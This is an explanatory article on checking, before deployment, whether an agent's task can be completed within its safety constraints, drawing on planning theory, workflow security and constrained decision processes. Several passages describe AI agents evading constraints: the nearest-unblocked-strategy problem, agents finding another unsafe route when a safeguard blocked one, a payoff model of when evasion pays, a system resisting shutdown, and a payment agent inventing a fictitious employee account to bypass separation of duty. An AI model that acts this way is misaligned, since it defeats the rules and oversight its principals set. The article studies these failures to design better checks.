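# Checking before deployment whether a task can be completed within safety constraints

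## What makes a task possible or impossible within its constraints

A feasibility check tests, before an agent starts work, whether any course of action would complete the task without breaking the rules that come with it. The agent can be a person, a robot or, increasingly, an AI agent, which is a language model that works through a job on its own by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Feasibility checks predate AI agents. A government preparing for war has limited workers and steel-making capacity, and it cannot carry out a mobilisation plan that needs more of either than it has. The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* used this example to distinguish calculating whether a plan stays within given limits from calculating which of the plans that do so is best.

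Whether an AI agent stays within its safety constraints depends partly on the agent and partly on whether the people who set the task left a permitted way to complete it. If they didn't, the agent can stop and say so, or it can look for a way that isn't permitted.

### Plans, policies and feasibility

The vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions for machines. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) describes the simplest version of a planning problem. The world has a finite set of states, the agent has a finite set of actions, and a function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s. If γ(s, a) is undefined, the agent cannot take a in s. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if the agent can take each action in turn from the starting state and end in a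 goal state.

One of Nau's examples has a robot, two containers and three loading docks. The robot is at dock 2, holding a container that belongs at dock 1. It can complete the task by driving to dock 1 and putting the container down. A safety rule that bars driving from dock 1 to dock 3 does not affect this plan. But a rule that bars driving from dock 2 to dock 1 makes the task impossible, because dock 2 connects only to dock 1 and the robot can put a container down only where it stands.

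A constraint is a rule on what the agent may do, spend or risk while working on a task. A plan is permitted if it breaks none of the constraints. A task is feasible if at least one permitted plan reaches the goal to the required standard, and infeasible if none does. A new constraint can remove permitted plans but never create one, so adding constraints to a fixed task can make it infeasible but can't make an infeasible task feasible.

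When outcomes are uncertain, a fixed sequence of actions is too rigid. The agent instead needs a policy, which Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* defines as a partial function from states to actions. An example is "Ring the bell; if nobody answers, try the back door." *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes the set of permitted policies as {π : f(π) ≤ 0}, where f(π) is above zero if policy π violates the constraint. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward.) This set is rarely empty, because an agent that does nothing usually violates no constraint. A task is infeasible when no policy in the set reaches the goal often enough. Simon treated a minimum pay-off as another constraint, so that a single test covers both safety and success.

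### Existence, ability and belief

Suppose that at 5:20 pm a man with a bad back asks his neighbour to collect a prescription from a pharmacy that closes at 6 pm. She has a bicycle but must not ride on the pavement or through red lights, and the pharmacist gives medicine only to someone with a signed note from the patient.

A permitted plan exists, because the legal route takes twenty-five minutes and the man can sign a note. If he were too ill to sign, there would be no permitted plan, even for a champion cyclist.

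The plan exists even though this neighbour can't carry it out reliably. Its route runs through one-way streets where she gets lost about half the time.

Her believed feasibility is her own estimate of whether she can finish by permitted means. If she wrongly thinks the pharmacy closes at half past five, she may turn down an errand she could have run, or ride through red lights to save minutes she didn't need. Giving up on a feasible task is a false stop, and carrying on with an infeasible one is a false continue. She would commit a false continue if she set off without any note and argued with the pharmacist until closing time.

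The repairs differ as well. Riding lessons do nothing about a missing signature.

It can be hard to separate whether a plan exists from whether an agent can follow it. Simon pointed out that part of an agent's "environment" may lie inside its own skin, because a runner's top speed limits their options as firmly as a fence does. For AI agents, a workable convention is to treat tools, permissions, time and money as determining whether a plan exists, and skill and reliability as determining whether the agent can follow it. Nau lists ways a valid plan can fail during execution: the robot's gripper slips on the doorknob, a navigation error takes it to the wrong room, or somebody loads the wrong object onto it. Nau also lists a locked door, which can belong in either category. If the door is normally open but happened to be locked that day, execution failed. If the door is always locked and the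 robot never had a key, the planner's model was wrong and no valid plan existed.

### Hard limits, average limits and delays

Constraints can be absolute or statistical, and a task may be feasible under one reading and infeasible under another. Of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues catalogue, three matter most for feasibility. A hard constraint must hold with probability 1. An expected cumulative constraint limits the total harm in a run, averaged over all the runs the policy might produce. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any violation.

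Whether a policy is acceptable can depend on whether the constraint limits the average number of violations, limits the chance of any violation, or forbids violations entirely. For example, suppose hypothetical policy A commits fifty violations in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest, while hypothetical policy B commits one violation in every second run. Both average 0.5 violations per run, so a cap of 0.5 on the average allows both. A 5% cap on the chance of any violation allows A, at 1%, but excludes B, at 50%. A hard constraint, which permits no violations, excludes both.

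Designers often replace a chance constraint with an average one, which is easier to compute with. The replacement is safe in one direction, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into the cost function. For a run of T+1 states and a tolerated probability δ, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state earns back δ/(T+1). The total comes to the number of unsafe states minus δ, and a policy that keeps the average total at or below zero keeps the chance of any violation at or below δ. (This is exact if late costs count as much as early ones. If the calculation discounts late costs, the guarantee slips by an amount that shrinks as the discounting weakens.)

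A policy can meet the risk limit and still fail the substitute. Policy A's risk of 1% is well inside the 5% limit, but its average of 0.5 violations is ten times what the substitute allows. If A were the only policy that completed the task, a feasibility check based on the substitute would report a feasible task as infeasible.

Constraints also differ in how they affect a plan. Some forbid an action outright, such as writing to the live database. Others only delay it, for example by letting the agent write there once a colleague has approved the change. In planning terms, the approval is an extra precondition, and the plan can still work if it includes a step to obtain it. The action becomes impossible if the colleague never answers, or if the deadline or budget runs out first, which can be calculated. A preference, such as "keep the changes small if you can", is weaker than either kind of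 constraint, because a plan that ignores it is worse but still permitted.

### What a search does when its best route is blocked

When an agent chooses actions for their consequences and its designers block the action that scores best, the next best is often the most similar action that the block doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), illustrates this known weakness of forbidding particular actions with a hypothetical AI that has the goal of making people happy and starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so the AI moves on to cocaine, then to researching a new drug that is on no list, then to paying humans to administer the heroin, then to an advertising campaign for it. Each patch works until the AI is capable enough to think of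 more options. Businesses sometimes behave similarly when a lucrative practice becomes illegal, replacing it with a near copy that is just within the letter of the law.

The effect depends on a system searching for actions by their consequences in a domain with too many neighbouring options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can inspect every other square, so the problem does not arise. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the entry that he sees such difficulties mainly as arguments against building a system to maximise an explicit goal minus some ad hoc exclusions, a design he thought looked doomed anyway. He may be right about advanced systems, but much everyday work with AI agents takes roughly that form, with a task to finish and a list of things the agent must not do.

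*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one that tested agents carrying out transactions through software tools. Safeguards stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. When a safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. This is a single study, and the survey calls for replication. The completion rate also doesn't distinguish tasks with no permitted route from tasks where the agent missed one.

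### When evasion pays

Giving an agent a bounded goal, one it can satisfy completely, helps keep it from exploiting loopholes only if it can reach the goal by permitted means. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* uses the example of putting one strawberry on a plate. Once the strawberry is there, the agent has nothing more to gain from a loophole.

A small model shows how much that condition matters. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Evasion, meaning any route that breaks a constraint, succeeds with probability 0.95, but its effort and risk subtract 0.1, so it is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. The permitted route succeeds with probability p and has no such deduction, so it is worth p. Stopping is worth s. The agent chooses the option with the highest value.

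The agent complies when the permitted route's chance of success, p, is 0.9. When p is 0.2, it evades unless it values stopping at 0.85 or more (assuming it stops when the two options are tied). The agent's values are the same in both cases, and only p differs.

The model also shows what it would take to control the agent by other means. For the case where stopping is worth nothing, the table shows how far the cost of evasion would have to rise to make evasion unattractive, or how far its chance of success would have to fall if the cost stayed at 0.1.

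| Chance that the permitted route works | Cost of evasion needed | Or: chance of successful evasion needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.05 | no reduction |
| 0.5 | above 0.45 | below 0.6 |
| 0.2 | above 0.75 | below 0.3 |
| 0 | above 0.95 | below 0.1 |

Bounding the goal limits how much evasion can add. Since success is worth at most 1, switching away from the permitted route gains at most 1 − p before costs, so evasion isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. Without this bound, a good permitted route is no longer enough to prevent evasion. For example, if a trick could bring in ten times the ordinary success at the same odds and cost, it would be worth 9.4, compared with 0.9 for complying.

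For an infeasible task, the bottom row, the easiest thing to change is probably s, the value of stopping. A safe stop means ending or pausing the work within the constraints and reporting what blocked it. If an agent gets no credit for this, s is low, and only penalties and safeguards keep the agent from evading the constraints. But raising s can also make the agent stop too readily. At s = 0.85, it stops even on tasks where the permitted route would have worked four times out of five.

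### Agents that settle for good enough

The agent in the model compares every option and takes the best. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a less demanding procedure. The decision maker forms an aspiration for how good an option should be and takes the first one they find that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. Someone selling a house who will accept $15,000 does not need to know what every possible buyer would pay.

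Suppose an agent accepts any option worth at least 0.8, and evading its constraints is worth 0.85. If the permitted route is worth 0.9, the agent has no reason to search further and may never discover that evasion is possible. If the permitted route is worth only 0.2, the agent keeps searching and will accept evasion when it finds it.

This is reassuring only if the agent finds the permitted route first. Simon observed that when options arrive one at a time, their order determines the choice, and that no theory predicted the order for problems such as chess. A satisficer that finds evasion first will take it even in the feasible case, because 0.85 exceeds the threshold of 0.8. A maximiser would have compared the two routes and complied. So it helps to give the agent a known permitted plan at the start, rather than only confirming that one exists.

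In Simon's account, a satisficer that has found no satisfactory option can lower its aspiration or widen the set of options it considers. He called an organism that tends to widen its options the more persistent one. When he informally tried an awkward business problem on students and friends, they were very reluctant to keep to the options the problem allowed and tried to invent new ones. This kind of persistence is risky in an agent with an infeasible task. An agent that lowers its aspiration far enough will accept reporting that it could not finish.

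*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than sixty years of work on the idea in economics, psychology and management. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but it can do very well when they are not. Agents working on real computer systems seldom know the probabilities, so satisficing is at least a plausible description of how a sensible agent would choose. The review does not settle the empirical question of whether language models choose this way.

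### Scruples and mistaken odds

In the model, the agent acts on its own estimate of whether the permitted route will work. If it estimates a 0.2 chance of success, it evades the constraints even when the true chance is 0.9. An agent that wrongly gives a hopeless route a 0.9 chance complies at first, but may turn to evasion as its attempts fail. A feasibility check therefore solves only part of the problem if the agent never learns the result. Researchers have begun to measure agents' beliefs about whether the permitted route will work.

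An agent may also follow a constraint for its own sake. Most people who do not steal have never calculated whether theft would benefit them. In the model, such an agent either penalizes evasion so heavily that no value of p could justify it or leaves evasion out of the comparison, so it stays within the constraints even when p is zero. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses basing AI safety on such motives, but acknowledges that an AI that also cares about long-term results might look for the nearest unblocked strategy that its principles allow. For example, an AI that will not lie could still look for a true statement that misleads.

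Under Arbital's principle, designers need strong safeguards, but they also should not run a search for ways around those safeguards and count on it finding nothing. Barriers should be fallbacks, like the concrete shell around a reactor that nobody plans to let melt down. How to achieve this is a major open problem, according to the page, because the searches people want contain searches they do not want. For example, a capable enough system looking for any way to fetch the coffee will also look for ways to prevent its own shutdown. An infeasible task can start an unwanted search by accident, because an agent that keeps looking after every permitted option has failed can find only forbidden ones.

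## Finding a permitted plan or proving that none exists

A planning program can often determine whether a permitted plan exists before an agent takes its first step. The task must be in a form the program can search, and the classic one is STRIPS, named after a Stanford planning system from 1971. Where Nau's definition has a set of states, a STRIPS task lists facts that can be true or false. In the notation of *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017), a state s is the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions, which must all be in s, a list of facts it adds (add) and a list of facts it deletes (del). Taking the action changes s to (s \ del) ∪ add, which removes the facts in del and then adds those in add. The agent has finished when every goal fact is in the state.

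In a small task adapted from *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010), a robot in room 0 has to get to room 1. Door 1 leads from room 0 to room 1, door 2 leads from room 0 to room 2, and both are locked. Key 1 is in room 2 and key 2 is in room 0, and each opens the door with its number. The robot can pick up a key in the room where it stands, unlock a door it has the key for, and walk through an unlocked door. It can reach room 1 in seven actions: take key 2, unlock door 2, go to room 2, take key 1, return to room 0, unlock door 1, and go to room 1.

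### How constraints enter the model

Banning an action removes it from the planning problem. If the robot may not unlock door 2, it can never fetch key 1, and the task is infeasible.

A ban on a state translates into extra preconditions on the actions that would lead to it. Suppose the two doors must never be unlocked at the same time. Unlocking door 1 then requires door 2 to be locked, and unlocking door 2 requires door 1 to be locked. A robot that can only unlock doors has no permitted plan, but one that can also lock them still does, because it can lock door 2 behind it after fetching key 1.

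Checking a rule about the order of events requires a record of past events. Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, gave household robots rules such as "you have to enter living room before bathroom". The robot's current location doesn't show where it has been, so the modeller adds a fact, "has been in the living room", which becomes true when the robot enters that room and is a precondition for entering the bathroom. Another of their rules is that the robot must close the fridge if it has ever opened it. If the fridge starts out closed, this amounts to adding "the fridge is closed" to the goal.

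Rules that are harmless individually can together make a task impossible. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a second rule requires the robot to enter the bedroom before the living room. If a third rule required it to enter the bathroom before the bedroom, a robot starting in the kitchen could never enter any of the three rooms.

### Searching, and running out of places to search

A planner can find a witness plan by starting from the initial state, trying every available action, then every action available after that, and stopping when it reaches a goal state. Good planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and try the most promising ones first. If there is no plan, these estimates help much less, because the planner has to work through every reachable state or show that the remaining ones cannot lead to a goal. A task with 100 true-or-false facts has 2^100 possible states,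 which is more than 10^30.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A program can limit its memory use by repeatedly splitting the search in half. To find out whether state B is reachable from state A in N steps, it tries every possible halfway state C and checks whether A leads to C, and C to B, in N/2 steps each. It then checks each half the same way. It needs to store only about one halfway state per halving, or about a hundred states for a plan of 2^100 steps, although the search can take an extremely long time.

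Bylander's result holds even if every action has just two preconditions and two effects, so keeping individual actions simple does not guarantee that planning is easy. But the result describes the worst case, and many practical tasks are far easier.

### Ignoring what actions undo

Planners therefore run fast tests first. The best known is the delete relaxation, which ignores the delete lists, so a fact stays true once it becomes true. Bylander had noted that planning is easy when no action needs a fact to be false or makes one false. The planner starts with the initial facts, adds every fact that the available actions would add, and repeats until nothing new appears. Since facts are never removed, there can't be more rounds than facts.

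Any plan for the real task also works in the relaxed one, because at every step, every fact that is true in the real task is also true in the relaxed one. So if the relaxed task has no plan, neither does the real task. For the robot that may not unlock door 2, the program adds "holds key 2" to its collection in the first round and finds nothing to add in the second. It stops without reaching "in room 1", which proves that the task is infeasible.

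A relaxed plan, however, doesn't prove that the original task has a permitted plan. In the earlier example, a robot that can't lock doors must never have both doors unlocked at once. After the robot unlocks door 2, the relaxed task counts that door as both locked and unlocked, so the rule never blocks an action and the relaxed task has a plan. The test also misses limits on anything an agent uses up, such as a budget or a single-use approval, because the relaxed task never removes what has been spent. Many constraints on AI agents are of this kind, so passing the test is weak evidence that a task is feasible.

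Eriksson and colleagues also cover stronger tests, which track combinations of facts. A test that tracks pairs would show that the robot can never hold key 1 while door 2 is locked. Unlocking door 1 requires that combination, so the task is infeasible. Tracking larger combinations detects more infeasible tasks but takes longer.

### Checking a verdict of "infeasible"

Planning researchers long put most of their effort into finding plans, but the 2016 Unsolvability International Planning Competition tested whether programs could detect that a task was unsolvable (the planning literature's word for infeasible). Each program had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task and could answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". Only correct "unsolvable" answers earned points. To prevent programs from scoring well by answering "unsolvable" on every difficult task, the organisers included hard solvable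 tasks and disqualified a program from a whole domain (a family of tasks) if it called one of them unsolvable. A feasibility check for AI agents also needs an "unknown" answer, since a planner that runs out of time has not shown that the task is infeasible.

*Fast Downward Aidos* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) describes three competition entries, each a portfolio that combines existing and new techniques. According to the record of the later code release, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), all three proved more tasks unsolvable than any other competitor.

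The penalty discouraged guessing, but users outside a competition don't know the right answer in advance. They had no choice but to trust a planner's "unsolvable" blindly, as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert wrote in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*. Their remedy is an infeasibility certificate, which a separate program can check. It describes a set of states with three properties:

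- The initial state is in the set.
- No goal state is in the set.
- No action leads from a state in the set to a state outside it.

An agent that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. Every infeasible task has at least one such set, because the states reachable from the start form one. The hard part is describing the set briefly. For the robot that can't lock doors, one sentence is enough: the robot is not in room 1, door 1 is locked, and either door 2 is unlocked or the robot is still in room 0 with key 1 in room 2. A checker can confirm that no permitted action leaves this set by going through the actions one by one. While door 2 is locked, the robot has no key to door 1. Once door 2 is unlocked, the rule forbids unlocking door 1, and nothing can lock door 2 again.

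When the delete relaxation proves a task infeasible, producing a certificate takes almost no extra computation, because the certificate is just the statement that all the facts the relaxed search never reached are false. Checking a certificate in a suitable logical form takes time polynomial in its length, but the certificate can be very long.

Eriksson and colleagues tested infeasibility certificates on 702 infeasible tasks. A planner guided by the delete relaxation proved 212 of them infeasible within 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. When it also had to write certificates, it managed 136, and the checker, with four hours per task, confirmed 123. With another search method, the planner proved 223 tasks infeasible without certificates and 191 with them, and the checker confirmed 155. This was a first, untuned implementation, and the overhead was smaller than one might expect. The larger problem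 is that both planners failed on more than two thirds of the tasks even without certificates.

Programs that check a planner's output can also be wrong. *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2020) cites a study that used a formally verified program to show that two standard tools for validating plans had bugs in edge cases.

### Finding the change that would unblock a task

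Reporting only that a task is infeasible is of little use to the person who set it. Göbelbecker and colleagues use the term "excuse" for a small change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. In their example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. It would help if the robot reported that it could do the job with the door unlocked.

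They rule out weakening the goal, because ignoring part of a request doesn't explain why it can't be met. They also rule out changing any fact that contributes directly to the goal, because otherwise the robot could always answer that it would succeed if it were already in room 1. Among the remaining changes, they prefer those that include nothing unnecessary and those that explain the others.

In the paper's original version of the key puzzle, key 2 is in room 1, so each key is behind the door that the other one opens. Moving both keys to room 0 would be an excuse, but moving one is enough. "Door 1 is locked" is a poor excuse, since the robot could unlock that door if key 1 were in room 0. Explanations are sometimes circular. The robot could open door 2 if it had key 2, and it could get key 2 if door 2 were open, because it could then fetch key 1 and unlock door 1. The paper compares this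 to the song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and accepts any excuse in the circle as good.

An excuse is a change to an unsolvable task that makes it solvable. A planner can find one if the task is given artificial actions that change facts. The planner may use these actions only at the start of the plan, and each carries such a large penalty that an optimal planner chooses the changes with the lowest total penalty. The artificial actions in the resulting plan are the excuse, and the remaining actions solve the changed task. Researchers tested this on standard planning problems from which they had deleted facts or objects. A fast search that didn't guarantee the lowest-penalty excuse usually took seconds, though in a storage domain it could take many minutes or fail. A search for the lowest-penalty excuse often reached the 30-minute limit. Finding excuses is theoretically as hard as planning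 itself if the number of new objects an excuse may introduce is limited. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable.

An excuse is close to what an AI agent should report when it stops safely, but the penalty assigned to each change needs some thought. If supplying a missing signature and switching off an active safety lock carry the same penalty, the planner may well recommend switching off the lock. The people who set the constraints can make the penalty for such changes prohibitively high, so that the report includes only changes someone might reasonably approve.

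### When the obstacle is who may do what

The same problem arose in office work before it arose for AI agents. A company may require one employee to prepare a payment, a second to approve it and a third to send it, so that no one can commit fraud alone. Security researchers call this separation of duty. In *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, dos Santos and Ranise (2017) point out that such rules can make a workflow impossible to complete without breaking them. The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether the available staff can complete every step within the rules.

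Suppose Ana and Ben both have permission for all three steps. They can't complete the payment, because one of them would have to do two steps. If Chloe joins with the same permissions, the three of them can complete it. If any one of them is off sick, the other two can't.

Having more people doesn't always make a workflow feasible. If only Ana may approve and only Ana may pay, but the same person may not do both, a hundred more colleagues who can prepare payments make no difference. An early mistake can also block a workflow that was feasible at the start. If Chloe is the only one who may pay, and she prepares the payment, she can no longer pay it and nobody else can either. An agent can make this mistake if it assigns the steps one by one and checks only that each assignment is allowed at the time. Giving the agent a complete witness plan prevents this.

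Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that deciding whether people can be assigned to every step of a workflow without breaking its rules is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. They also found an error in an earlier algorithm that was claimed to be fast, and its author confirmed it. However, their hardness proof relies on workflows with many more steps than people, which are rare in practice. When the only rules are that certain steps need different people, they give a method that takes time proportional to k^(k+1) · n, where k is the number of steps and n is the size of the problem description. For three steps, that is 81n. A step that k or more people may perform can always be filled, because the other steps occupy at most k − 1 of them. The method therefore only needs to search assignments for steps with fewer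 than k candidates, and there are at most k^k of these assignments.

This guarantee does not hold when rules refer to other relationships, such as working in the same department or having a conflict of interest. Wang and Li's later article, *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (2010), translates the problem into propositional logic and solves it with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true.

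A workflow that can be completed when everybody is present may become impossible when someone is absent. Wang and Li distinguish absences before work begins, absences that start partway through and last, and absences after which people return. Four people with full permissions can complete the payment despite any of these kinds of absence, as long as only one person is away at a time. Absences are harder to work around when rules tie steps together. In Wang and Li's university grant procedure, the account manager who reviews a proposal must also submit it. If there are two account managers and one is away from the start, the other can do both steps. But if one reviews the proposal and then goes home ill, the other may not submit it. Whether it would help to wait for the reviewer to return depends on the deadline.

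### What a yes and a no are worth

A witness plan can be tested by running it, in a sandbox or under supervision. If the model was wrong about whether a door was locked or an account had access, the run fails and people find out. The run has to include a check on the constraints as well as on the result, since a modeller who forgot a rule may get a plan that reaches the goal by breaking it. (When outcomes are uncertain, one successful run also says little about how often the plan works.)

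There is no comparable test for "infeasible". A certificate covers every sequence of the actions in the model, but it does not cover actions that the modeller left out. Suppose Ana and Ben have an AI agent that processes payments, with administrator rights on the company's system. The model contains two users and the actions prepare, approve and pay, and a planner correctly proves that no permitted plan exists within it. The agent then creates an account for a fictitious third employee, uses it to approve the payment, and pays. The certificate was still valid, because creating accounts was not one of the modelled actions.

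Loopholes are actions like this one, which the real system allows but the model omits. The proof is therefore a good reason not to assign the task, or to bring in a third person first, but an agent working on the task anyway could still get the payment through.

The modeller may also have left out a permitted action. If a manager at another branch is allowed to approve payments, the task was feasible, and acting on the certificate is a false stop. Göbelbecker and colleagues had a similar problem in a household-robot project. The vision system sometimes failed to detect an object on a table, so the planner found no plan for any goal that needed the object. Excuses are useful here too. If the planner reports that the task would be solvable given a cup on the table, a person can check whether one is there.

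### Translating written rules into formal ones

Most tasks and rules are first written in ordinary prose, and someone has to translate them into a language such as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL domain file defines the available actions, and a problem file gives the objects, starting facts and goal of a particular task. Language models can now do much of this translation, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well they do it.

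Language models do well when they translate only the goal into a formal language. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, phrased like informal instructions for testing video games. Half could not be expressed with the available facts and objects, and the correct response to those was to say so. Six models from 2025 were correct on 92% to 96% of the goals. Most of their mistakes were writing a formal goal for a request that could not be expressed, which each model did for two to four of the 45. A planner given such a goal might find a plan for something nobody had asked for. These mistakes were much more common before the researchers added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible to the prompt.

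Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had models write whole problem files for domain files that were already correct. On simple tasks where a program could compare meanings, Claude Opus 4.7's final files had the right meaning every time, and GPT-5.5's did in at least 93% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both. The two models did worse on tasks with durations and numeric quantities, where automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of their files but only 7% to 25% matched the reference version.

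That gap overstates the errors that matter here, because the comparison was strict and could count two files as different even if they described the same task. Some of the mismatches concerned what the plan should minimise, which doesn't affect whether a plan exists. Others were missing starting quantities, and a missing fuel level or budget can easily change the answer.

The automatic checks included a language model as critic. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 24 files, and the two matched on 13. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In the main experiments this critic was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, so a stronger one might do better.

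More basically, this procedure works as a feasibility check only if the task is already known to have a solution. It accepts a file only if a planner can solve it, and otherwise asks the model for a faithful, solvable version. If the task is infeasible, even a perfect translation fails the check, and the request pushes the model to change the problem until a plan appears. Repairs can also make a feasible task infeasible. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which generates planning files for robots from demonstrations, reports that automatic corrections did this to one of its cooking tasks. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single missing object or starting fact can leave a task without a solution.

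*PDDLCoder* (2026) tests translations by running the resulting plan in a separate environment, and counts a success only if every action can be carried out and the final state meets the goal. This catches plans that wrongly appear to show a task is feasible, but it can't catch a false verdict that a task is infeasible, because there is no plan to run.

Rules about the order of events are usually translated into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 distinct formulas, added rewritten versions of many of them, and described each in English in four ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered a formula with the right meaning in 68% to 69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 63% to 67%, and accuracy fell as the formulas grew. Some of the early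 errors came from the English descriptions. People reviewed the sentences that every model had got wrong, and rewriting 29% of the paraphrases raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points. Randomly generated formulas are also stranger than most office rules, but the same two models got only 69% to 76% right on an older benchmark with just 43 patterns.

Smaller and more specialised systems often produce well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time and the right meaning 27.8% of the time. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a setup built around the small open model Mistral-7B reached 92.8% for syntax and 38.5% for meaning.

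A formula can look reasonable and still misstate the rule it translates. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens, so a literal translation of "no payment until approval" requires that someone eventually approve the payment. A feasibility check built on this formula would count it as a violation if an agent asked for approval, got none, paid nothing and stopped, even though this is what the rule's author wanted. The weaker version of "until" expresses the rule correctly, because it is also true if approval never comes and no payment is ever made.

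People can catch such errors if they see the formula in a form they understand. Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical rules to translate each formula back into English, and the user must confirm the translation before the system continues. Yang and colleagues have an expert check the formula itself, citing evidence that even experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one.

Example runs are another safeguard. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced the benchmark with 43 patterns, supplies sample sequences of events with its sentences and formulas. For the payment rule, two runs would be enough to expose the mistake. The formula should reject a run that pays before approval and accept one that stops without approval or payment.

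## Checking feasibility when outcomes are uncertain

No witness plan is sure to work when servers can time out, wheels can slip and colleagues can turn down requests. A feasibility check must instead determine whether some policy reaches the goal often enough while breaking the constraints rarely enough. Constrained Markov decision processes express these requirements using probabilities and averages. Reachability analysis and reactive synthesis are usually stricter, establishing what an agent can guarantee whatever happens.

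### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and a limit on the expected total of each. To limit the chance of any violation, a modeller can charge 1 for the first violation in a run and nothing for later ones. The expected cost then equals the probability that a run contains a violation. (The state has to record whether one has happened yet.)

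Without constraints, a planner can work backwards from the end of the task and pick the best action in each state separately. This method fails when states share a limit on risk, because the risk an agent can take in one state depends on the risk it takes in the others. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of vehicles searching a disaster area, with a cap on the probability that a vehicle is in a dangerous region at any moment. They note that even finding a policy that respects such caps can be very hard.

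The usual remedy is to stop choosing actions state by state and choose how often each state and action should occur. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a version in which early steps count more than late ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

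Not every table of frequencies is possible, because an agent can't be in a state more often than it starts there or arrives there. For every state s, the frequencies must satisfy

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. Any non-negative table that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, and the policy is easy to recover. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability d(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

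Let D be the set of all such tables, and let C be the set of tables that meet the constraints. If taking a in s adds E(s, a) to a total limited to b, a table meets that constraint when Σ E(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ b. A minimum success rate can be written the same way, as a cap on failure. The task is feasible exactly when C and D overlap. Since every condition is linear in d, linear programming can find a table in both sets or prove that none exists.

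These linear programs get large, since a task with only 13 true-or-false facts already has more than 8,000 states. They can therefore be slow to solve, even though linear programs are among the easier optimisation problems. Grontas and colleagues timed a commercial solver, Gurobi, on random problems with 5,000 states, 10 actions and 10 constraints. It took 72 seconds when each action had few possible outcomes and 757 seconds when each had many. Their own method took 11 to 12 seconds but found slightly worse policies.

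### Choosing between two routes at random

Suppose an agent has two routes to a goal. The fast one succeeds 95% of the time and violates a rule 10% of the time. The cautious one succeeds 60% of the time and violates the rule 1% of the time. If the agent takes the fast route with probability q, its success rate is 0.60 + 0.35q and its violation rate is 0.01 + 0.09q.

If the task requires 80% success and at most 5% violations, q must be at least 0.571 to meet the success requirement and at most 0.444 to meet the violation limit. No value of q does both, so the task is infeasible. If the task requires only 75% success, q can be anything from 0.429 to 0.444. At q = 0.44, for instance, the agent succeeds 75.4% of the time and violates the rule 4.96% of the time. Neither route meets both requirements by itself, so a check that tried them one at a time would wrongly report the task as infeasible.

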